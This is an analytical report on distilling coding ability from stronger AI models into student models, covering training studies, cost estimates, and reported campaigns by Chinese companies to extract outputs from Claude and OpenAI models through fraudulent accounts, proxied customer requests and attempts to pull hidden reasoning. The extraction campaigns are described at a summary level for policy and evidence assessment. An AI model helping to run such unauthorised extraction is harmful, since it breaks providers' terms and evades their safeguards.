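If fine-tuning builds on what the student knows, a student may struggle to learn from a teacher far above its level. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested ten student models on mathematics. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights averaged 20.4% after learning from a teacher with 3 billion weights, but only 16.9% after learning from one with 72 billion. A student with 7 billion weights did better with the larger teacher, averaging 48.9% rather than 42.3%. Long reasoning traces also helped large students but held back small ones. A small model that specialised in mathematics was less affected, so the researchers suspected that lack of knowledge was part of the problem.

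*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran these experiments and included the students' scores from before training. Most of the students had become worse whichever teacher they learned from, so the original study had mostly compared how much worse each teacher made them. It had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removes a strong teacher's main advantage. On reasoning tasks where distillation did help, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that a much stronger teacher usually produced students at least as good as a weaker teacher's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions.

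Even so, a strong coding agent can be a poor teacher. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four teacher models solve computing problems, such as broken package installations, by typing commands. They trained student models on 8,100 successful runs from each teacher, all on the same tasks, then tested teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of similar problems.

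| Teacher | Teacher's score | 8B student | 32B student | Teacher's actions that followed a relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Claude was the strongest teacher but produced the weakest students. DeepSeek-V3.2 more often looked at a file or folder before changing it, while Claude tended to act directly. A student that copies the direct approach without Claude's ability to guess right will presumably make mistakes that it doesn't notice. To test this explanation, the researchers left some of DeepSeek's turns out of the loss. The 32B student scored 17.2% when they left out relevant checks and 19.1% when they left out the same number of turns at random. The difference is small, so other features of the trajectories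 probably matter too. The comparison of teachers also used only tasks that all four had solved, so Claude could not contribute solutions to problems that only it could solve.

Learning from a teacher with a different style can hurt a student that already reasons well. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on 80,000 answers to contest problems from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model. The student's score on OJBench, a set of contest problems, fell from 18.8% to 8.7%. The researchers then had the student write the connecting phrases ("Okay, let's see") and the teacher write the parts that solved the problem. Training on these joint answers raised the score to 25.4%, although the teacher had written over three-quarters of the text. The same data can have very different results depending on what the student has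 already learned. The joint answers also helped the base version of Qwen3-8B, but it finished nearly 18 points lower.

A difference in format alone can have a similar effect. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on o3-mini's successful runs made a coding agent worse because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its commands in separate turns. The agent learned to write thoughts and never used its tools. Joining each thought to the command that followed it solved the problem.

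Training on the student's own attempts can also fail when the gap between student and teacher is large. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) reports results for a student with 9 billion weights that scored 7.1 out of 100 on difficult programming problems. On-policy distillation from two teachers that scored over 30 cut the student's score to below 4. A third teacher was the same student after reinforcement learning had raised its score to 14.7. Distillation from that teacher raised the original student's score to 13.6. Fine-tuning the student on a strong teacher's traces did not raise its average score (6.9), but it raised the best score in five attempts from 15.1 to 20.2, so the student could do better work but did it less consistently.

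These failures don't set a fixed limit on how much stronger a teacher can be than its student, since strong teachers produced good students in many studies of contest problems and repositories. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found no simple rule based on size or model family for matching teachers with students. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more direct check, in which the student is given part of a correct solution and tries to finish it. An imitator may have to test several teachers.

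### Removing wrong answers

Programs are unusually easy to check, so student models might do best when trained only on correct ones. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues tested this for *OpenCodeReasoning*, using R1's solutions to contest problems that came with tests. They trained a student with 14 billion weights separately on all the solutions, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

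| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The failed programs produced the better student, but they also came from harder problems, so the experiment doesn't show that mistakes help. A fairer test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems. The result does show a hidden drawback of filtering out failed programs. R1 fails most often on hard problems, so the filter removes many of the examples a student could learn most from.

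Guha and colleagues also found little benefit from filtering. They collected 63,200 answers in each subject and tried several ways of choosing the better half. In mathematics, a random half worked better than a half that a GPT model had verified. In programming, using all the answers worked about as well as the best filter. Correctness does have some value, since training on failed solutions worked slightly less well than training on passing ones in Nvidia's experiment with short programs. Weaker students may need correct examples more. In the study by Yang, Tao and colleagues, training on 2,500 failed runs from DeepSeek-V3.2 brought the 32B student to 16.1%, slightly higher than training on 8,100 successful runs from Claude. The same failed runs brought the 8B student to only 3.5%.

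Losing the hard problems is especially costly in repository work. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that one teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, never produced a passing repair for 70% of its training issues. The usual filter leaves no examples at all for those. The paper's method, P2T, recovers many of them with the help of the repair that the project's own programmers wrote:

1. One language model works backwards from the human repair and lists what an agent would have to find out and do to arrive at it. A second model removes any item that an agent could not reasonably discover from the earlier ones.
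2. The teacher, which can't see the repair, writes several possible continuations of its work, each ten steps long. P2T may replace one step to steer a continuation towards the next item on the list.
3. An automatic check rejects a replacement if it names a file that the agent hasn't come across, or states a cause without evidence.
4. P2T picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps the first half of it, and repeats the process from there.
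5. If the final repair fails the tests, P2T discards the whole trajectory.

A 32B student trained on ordinary passing runs solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on P2T's trajectories solved 50.4%. Most of this 10.8-point gain came from having more issues to learn from. With P2T's data cut to the size of the ordinary set, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, and other combinations of student and teacher gained between 0.8 and 1.8 points. The reduced set was a random sample that presumably included some of the hard issues, so even this smaller gain may not come entirely from better steps.

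Tests therefore help imitation in programming mainly by confirming that a generated task can be solved, providing the rewards for reinforcement learning, and, in P2T, identifying a good solution to a problem the teacher had failed to solve. Cleaning the data is a less important benefit.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model can easily surpass a weak teacher, as Code Llama did after training on Mixtral's problems and solutions, but surpassing a strong one is harder. Filtering out failures can help, but it can't supply solutions that the teacher never finds. P2T avoids this limit by using human repairs, but its best student still scored far below Qwen3-Coder-480B, which solved 69.6% of the same benchmark in Nvidia's tests for SWE-HERO.

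A student model that learns from several teachers can combine their successes. Skywork's student beat some of its teachers, though not the best one tested.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling in principle, because its rewards come from running programs and not from the teacher. Without any teacher, it raised the score of Ma's student from 7.1 to 14.7, but the two strong models in the same study scored 30.4 and 35.0. Ma also added rewards for working programs after distillation from the stronger of the two. The student's score started this stage at 8.9, peaked at 9.2 and finished at 8.8. Nvidia's smaller contest model passed its teacher on one of three benchmarks, but it had already done so through distillation, before reinforcement learning began.

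When a student model outscores its teacher, the difference is sometimes noise. Li, Cao and colleagues trained one student that scored 90% on a set of 40 mathematics problems, where its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 75%. Another student, trained on the same traces but with all its weights adjusted, scored 70%. A student can also outscore its teacher on a skill the student already had. QwQ scored 42.5% on a test of following instructions, while a student trained on its traces scored 75.8%, but that student had scored 78.7% before training.

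These results include no clear case of a student overtaking a much stronger teacher at programming in general, but they show that the teacher's average performance is not a strict limit on the student's.

### What the scores measure

The ratings that made early chat imitations look good depended on more than ability. Across the student models trained by Wang, Ivison and colleagues, GPT-4's preference correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. A 7B student trained partly on GPT-written data won 48.6% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while a 65B student trained only on human-written data won 43.4%. But the larger model solved 44.6% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, against 29.1% for the smaller one, and more than twice as many school mathematics problems.

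This mistake is much harder to make when code is tested, so some of the contrast between chat and programming comes from comparing ratings with test results. But this difference in measurement can't explain all of it, because on the same test, HumanEval, students trained on code improved while the Berkeley group's chat students did not.

Student models also copy style in programming. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that SWE-smith's student used all the kinds of action that its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used, though with less variety. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use and its failed runs shared 19.3%, so similarity to Claude barely predicted whether the student had fixed the bug.

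### Where programming resembles chat

A program can pass its tests and still be dangerous to use, because a test checks only what its author thought to check. Suppose a company asks for a function that finds a customer by name. A program that pastes the name directly into a database command will find ordinary customers and pass the obvious tests. But an attacker could enter a "name" that contains a database command and read other customers' records. Even tests written for real repairs miss errors. *From Patches to Trajectories* cites audits in which some repairs passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions.

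Maintainability is even harder to test. A student might fix a fault by copying the same twenty lines into four files, where a good programmer would write them once. Both versions pass the tests, but anyone who later needs to change the copied lines has to find and edit all four copies. Poor design is similarly hard to detect and affects more of the program, because the problems it causes may appear only after months of further work.

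Someone also has to decide what a program should do before it can be tested. Contest problems and the issues in SWE-bench Verified come with that decision made. Much ordinary work begins with a vague request such as "make the export less confusing", and the programmer has to ask questions or make a sensible guess. A high score on either kind of benchmark is weak evidence of that skill.

For these parts of programming, an imitator faces much the same problem as the makers of the 2023 chatbots, because a person or another model has to judge the result, and neat comments and a confident explanation can hide a bad decision. A student may well learn some of its teacher's good judgement from enough examples, but pass rates alone can't show whether it has.

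## What imitation costs and what it leaves to be paid for

For a few thousand dollars, imitation can make a good open-weight model much better at repairing code. That doesn't include what one company spent developing the base model and another spent developing the teacher.

### What the makers of coding students paid

Alpaca and Vicuna cost a few hundred dollars each in 2023, and Vicuna's makers paid nothing for the teacher's outputs because they used conversations that people had already posted. Coding agents cost more because their makers also need working copies of software projects, and the teacher takes dozens of steps on each task.

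Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 creating the tasks for SWE-smith, whose student learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: $1,000 to insert bugs, $160 to have an agent install the projects and $200 to write issue reports. One of them also put in about 20 hours of work. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) later measured 100 of the project's trajectories and estimated that Claude's work cost about $0.41 per trajectory. Claude made 17,906 attempts to produce the 5,016 trajectories used in training, so the failures and surplus successes more than tripled the cost of each one used.

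| Part of the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Making the tasks | $1,360 |
| Teacher's attempts, including failures | $7,400 |
| Fine-tuning, at $0.056 per trajectory | $280 |
| Base model | nothing |

The total is about $9,000. The true figure may be higher because Shen and colleagues scaled their measurements down to fairly short trajectories. However, a limit of $2 per attempt kept the teacher's bill below $36,000. The base model was free because Alibaba had trained it and released the weights.

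Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, made their own student more cheaply by using an open-weight teacher and dropping the tests. They pointed the teacher at a random function, told it vaguely that something was wrong, and let it make a change. The teacher then described the change in writing and tried to reproduce it from the description alone. If the second version shared enough lines with the first, the researchers added the trajectory to the training set. Filtering trajectories this way worked about as well as filtering them with tests or not filtering them at all, though the researchers suspect that correctness matters more once a student has learned the basic skills.

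With 16,000 of these trajectories, the student solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified, against 50.5% for its teacher. This cost $2,987, about $2,100 for running the teacher and $900 for fine-tuning. A student trained for $75 had already reached 33.5%, so spending forty times as much added only 13 points. The researchers extrapolate that reaching 50% by the same method would cost far more, giving a figure of $15,000 in one part of the paper and $47,000 in another.

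Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, costs more at this level. Shen and colleagues calculate that training SkyRL's agent this way took $9,202 of computing to reach a score of 39.4%, and that their own method would reach the same score for $352.

### Pricing 5,000 trajectories today

An imitator of a current proprietary model would pay today's prices. At every step, the program running an agent sends the model the whole session so far. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, known as cached input, so the bill has three parts:

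cost = trajectories × (cached tokens × cached price + new input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Shen and colleagues measured an average of 35 calls per trajectory, which used about 749,000 cached tokens, 24,000 new input tokens and 7,700 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $0.20, $8 and $40 per million tokens, respectively. At those prices, one trajectory costs $0.15 + $0.19 + $0.31 = $0.65, and 5,000 cost about $3,300.

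Longer tasks cost disproportionately more. A session with four times as many steps makes four times as many model calls, each with about four times as much history, so the cached tokens increase about sixteenfold. The table shows both cases. Prices for the cheaper Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), and the input and output prices for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's cached price is the one OpenAI lists for ChatGPT, on the assumption that it also applies to the API.

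| Teacher | Price per million tokens (cached / new / output) | 5,000 short trajectories | 5,000 trajectories four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.10 / $1 / $5 | $690 | $7,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.20 / $2 / $10 | $1,400 | $14,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 / $8 / $40 | $3,300 | $22,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1 / $10 / $50 | $6,900 | $72,000 |

These figures apply if the imitator keeps every trajectory. If it keeps only successes and the teacher succeeds 36% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on SWE-smith's tasks, every figure nearly triples, for a full range of about $700 to $200,000. The figures exclude the cost of making tasks and Anthropic's surcharge for storing text in the cache. The surcharge would add perhaps a fifth to the short cases. The figures are also for a teacher that writes no more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and a model that reasons at length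 before each command would write much more.

### Pricing 16 million exchanges

Anthropic has attributed about 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies. The price of these exchanges depends mostly on their length, so the next table shows the total for three possible lengths, at the same list prices.

| What each exchange contains | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
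|---|---|---|---|
| One step of a short agent session | $63,000 | $300,000 | $630,000 |
| 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | $96,000 | $770,000 | $960,000 |
| 1,000 tokens in, 10,000 out | $820,000 | $6.5 million | $8.2 million |

Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which would lower the bottom estimate for ordinary questions to about $50,000. The range is therefore roughly $50,000 to $8 million, and the lower half seems likelier. According to a 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges, whereas 16 million answers of 10,000 tokens each would total 160 billion. The agencies add that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, so they may have paid less than list price.

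Reasoning traces for hard contest problems are much longer. Ficek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about 120,000 tokens per answer on the 2025 informatics olympiad problems. If all 1.2 million traces for their smaller student had been that long, the teacher would have written 145 billion tokens, which would cost $1.4 million at Sonnet 5's output price and $7.2 million at GPT-6 Astra's. The true count is probably well below that, because many of the training problems were easier. Still, copying contest programming can cost a hundred times as much as copying basic repository work.

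### The price of a frontier model

Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). SWE-smith's $9,000 is less than a thousandth of that. The smaller sum closed about 65% of the gap to Claude on one benchmark of Python repairs and almost none of it in other programming languages, so the two sums paid for very different things.

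The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. Even $8 million for teacher outputs would be a small percentage of that cost.

A final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A follower that already knows which ideas work could skip many of those experiments, and this may save it more than any reduction in the cost of the final run.

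A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers would still have a large research bill. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025. At the prices above, 13 million exchanges would cost at most $6.6 million, or under 5% of that. The periods don't match exactly, but MiniMax was clearly paying for a lot of research besides the answers.

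### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure for a cheap Chinese model is the $5.576 million in the DeepSeek-V3 technical report of December 2024. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for about 96% of the hours. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 hours, or $10,000. DeepSeek stated in the report that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model.

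The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. They are right that the figure is not a full development cost. But they don't estimate the missing amount where they make this criticism in their advisory, and buying the data was probably not the largest omission. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied (10% to 23%), all of that computing would have cost around $25 million to $58 million. Teacher outputs would have to be very numerous or very long to add as much to the figure.

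The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original V3, so they can't have contributed to the run that cost $5.6 million, though they could have contributed to later versions.

The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what American companies spent on developing the abilities, rather than what DeepSeek paid for the answers. That would be a reasonable complaint about who bears the cost of research, but it wouldn't mean that DeepSeek's figures are wrong.

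### What the imitator still has to buy

Pretraining is the largest expense missing from the students' budgets. DeepSeek's figures suggest the proportions: over $5.3 million for pretraining and $10,000 for everything done to the model after extending its context. An imitator avoids this expense only while other companies keep releasing strong base models. If they stopped, it would have to pretrain its own or keep using an ageing one.

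A company that copies a model also needs computers to run the copy. Nvidia fine-tuned its larger contest student on 128 GPUs but used up to 760 to run it during the olympiad. A company with millions of users needs far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expect to invest nearly $700 billion this year and that the industry is still not buying enough computing power to meet demand. A small student is cheaper to run than its teacher, but the total cost still grows with the number of users.

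An imitator also cannot collect answers that the teacher does not give. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only to a limited set of customers, and less capable models answer many of the biology and cybersecurity queries sent to Fable 5.2. An imitator without special access would therefore collect weaker answers on those subjects. Shen and colleagues found that students can slightly exceed their teachers, at least on a single repository, but they expect these gains to level off. They think reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve further once a developer has caught up and has no stronger teacher. The developer then has to pay for its own experiments, including the ones that fail.

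### How far behind the copies are

If distillation lets followers catch up quickly, open-weight models should trail the best proprietary ones by only a short time. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. It estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, trailed by seven months on average as of the start of 2026, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months since 2023. The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different models, so neither is a precise measure of how long copying takes.

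One would expect imitators to lag by some months whether or not they use distillation. Distillation takes time because an imitator has to wait for a model's release, collect its answers and train on them. Denain and Wu point out that followers also learn from publications and rumours, study a model's behaviour to work out how its makers built it, or simply learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. Followers also do their own pretraining and reinforcement learning, on computing power that gets cheaper each year.

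Denain and Wu checked the companies' spending for signs of catching up. A follower that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, at 23% compared with OpenAI's 10%. But Z.ai's was only 12%, and MiniMax's also falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded from the training costs. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and even a clear result would not have shown whether the followers relied on distillation or on other ways of learning what works.

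The lag may also be longer than it looks, because developers measure it with benchmarks, and imitation raises scores most on the kinds of task the imitator chose to copy. Measuring how much of the lag distillation removes would require comparing similar developers with and without access to a stronger model's answers. So far, only the small experiments with student models come close to that.

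## Reported campaigns to copy proprietary models

Nobody has made that comparison for the large Chinese AI companies, but American developers and the US government have published a good deal about what they say those companies took from American models. Their accusations combine three claims: that a company collected a proprietary model's outputs, that it trained its own models on them, and that this training gave those models their abilities. The public evidence of collection is fairly strong. There is less evidence of training, and hardly any showing how much of the companies' coding ability came from it.

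### Anthropic's figures

Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and one reply, so a single agent session can contain dozens. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

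In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger figures that covered more companies.

| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Period | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
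|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | – | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | – | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | – | Reasoning, grading, safe answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | May–July 2026 | Agent tasks, software engineering, kernel development, long tasks |
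| Moonshot | September | over 23 million | May–July 2026 | Claude's reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Claude's reasoning, grading, training tasks with solutions and tests |
| Xiaomi | September | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | New answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

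The September report also accuses SenseTime and, again, MiniMax, but gives no counts for either. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

Most of these exchanges belong to campaigns whose targets included programming. MiniMax and Moonshot account for 99% of the February total, and Alibaba for about four-fifths of the September one. But the share that concerned programming is unknown, because Anthropic does not break the exchanges down by subject, and "tool use" can mean booking a flight as well as running tests on a program.

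Not every exchange produced training data. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build the company's systems for developing models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did it with selected customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, so many of those requests presumably concerned programming.

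### OpenAI's report and the government advisory

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the operation on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all of it was related. The operation was far smaller than those Anthropic describes. It targeted reasoning in general, which would help a student model with programming as well as other subjects.

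The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in an advisory issued on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They list software engineering among the abilities that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax copied, and coding among those that StepFun copied. Their list for DeepSeek has nine items, including legal work, writing and agentic functions, but not software engineering.

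The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, too late for either to have been used in the original version of V3 or R1.

Later versions of V3 explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for a series of updates, and it released V3.2 in December 2025, late enough to have been trained on outputs from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before either model was released. So the claim about V3 could be true if the agencies meant the whole series and gave the wrong end date for the period, but the claim about R1 can't be true for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

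Other entries look careless too. The advisory includes a "GPT-4 Nano", although OpenAI never released a model by that name (it did release GPT-4.1 nano). GPT-oss-20b, listed as one of Moonshot's sources, is not a proprietary model. The campaigns may still have happened, but these errors make the advisory poor evidence about which outputs went into which model.

### How good the evidence of collection is

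Anthropic identified the companies named in its February disclosure using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had noticed the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

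OpenAI has made a similar accusation based on its own records. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. It is hard to believe that several competing developers all mistook ordinary customers for rival laboratories, especially when the counts run to many millions.

However, outsiders can't check the counts. SCSP, an American think tank that wants to protect the US lead, calls them "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. OpenAI named Moonshot without publishing technical evidence, and told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

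The number of official accusers also makes the evidence look more independent than it is. In an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. But the committees drew on the agencies' advisory and consulted American developers. They also received classified briefings, which may contain better evidence, but readers can't judge it.

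All the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and used its February disclosure to argue for them. The limits might look useless if Chinese companies had caught up through their own ingenuity, but they might still be working if the companies had copied. The House committees want Congress to support American open-weight models and to punish illicit extraction.

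These interests give more reason to doubt the accusers' claims about what the copying achieved than their counts of exchanges. A developer would take a considerable risk by inventing millions of exchanges and attributing them to a named rival, whereas a claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is hard to disprove. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk for training. The settlement weakens Anthropic's position as an injured party but does not affect whether its logs are accurate.

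### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence (2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

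That complaint is fair when applied to the public advisory. The general defence of distillation is less relevant, since Anthropic and the agencies both call the technique legitimate. They object to the companies using models without permission, which the ministry's statement doesn't address.

The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, because American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models. Some do, including Thinking Machines, which began fine-tuning its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *America’s Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, and Sequoia notes that Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from it, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. The example shows that companies in both countries find distillation useful, but not that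 they got the outputs on the same terms.

Chinese officials seem to have been more conciliatory in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a meeting in Chengdu in July at which American officials raised the issue. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

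In September 2025, before most of these accusations, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also wrote that the pretraining data for R1's base model came from web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The denial covers only the charge that R1, an early model, copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, and leaves open what DeepSeek did with Claude's answers in 2026.

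### Whether the companies trained on the outputs

Collecting a model's answers doesn't prove that a company trained on them, because it might have used them to test its own model, compare products or get work done. But it is hard to think of a reason other than training to save a rival's reasoning on this scale.

The best public evidence comes from papers by Chinese researchers, which Reuters found among more than 300 documents. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in several languages for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using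 GPT-4o to write plans for dividing a programming problem among several agents, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

These papers show that people in China train models on the outputs of American models. But the projects they describe are small, and American universities publish similar papers. None of the three shows what went into the flagship models of the companies that Anthropic and the agencies accuse.

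For those models, the public has to rely on the accusers' claims. Anthropic says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In some cases, Anthropic may have been able to see the training unusually directly. It says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor the training runs, so Anthropic could have told from the requests what the data were for. It also says that Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, processing 770,609 exchanges in ten days.

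The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have influenced it. He bases this argument, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, on the timing of the releases, not on inside knowledge. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable, and says that nearly all the customer requests Moonshot passed on to Claude in the period it examined went to Opus models. Moonshot may have got Fable data some other way, but the agencies don't explain how they know it used any.

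Some Chinese models have also introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, since a model trained to predict the next word picks up phrases that recur in its data. This is some evidence of such fine-tuning, but a model could also learn to call itself Claude from conversations that people have posted online, much as DeepSeek says its base model absorbed OpenAI's answers.

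### How much of the coding ability it explains

The companies collected enough exchanges to make a difference. If a code-repair session takes about 35 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would amount to about 370,000 sessions, more than Nvidia used to bring its SWE-HERO student model close to its teacher. Alibaba's 151 million would amount to over 4 million.

That comparison only shows what that much data can do for a model that has barely learned to work as an agent. MiniMax and Alibaba have their own agent training data and reinforcement learning, so their models might have reached most of the same ability without Claude. In that case, the same data would have added much less.

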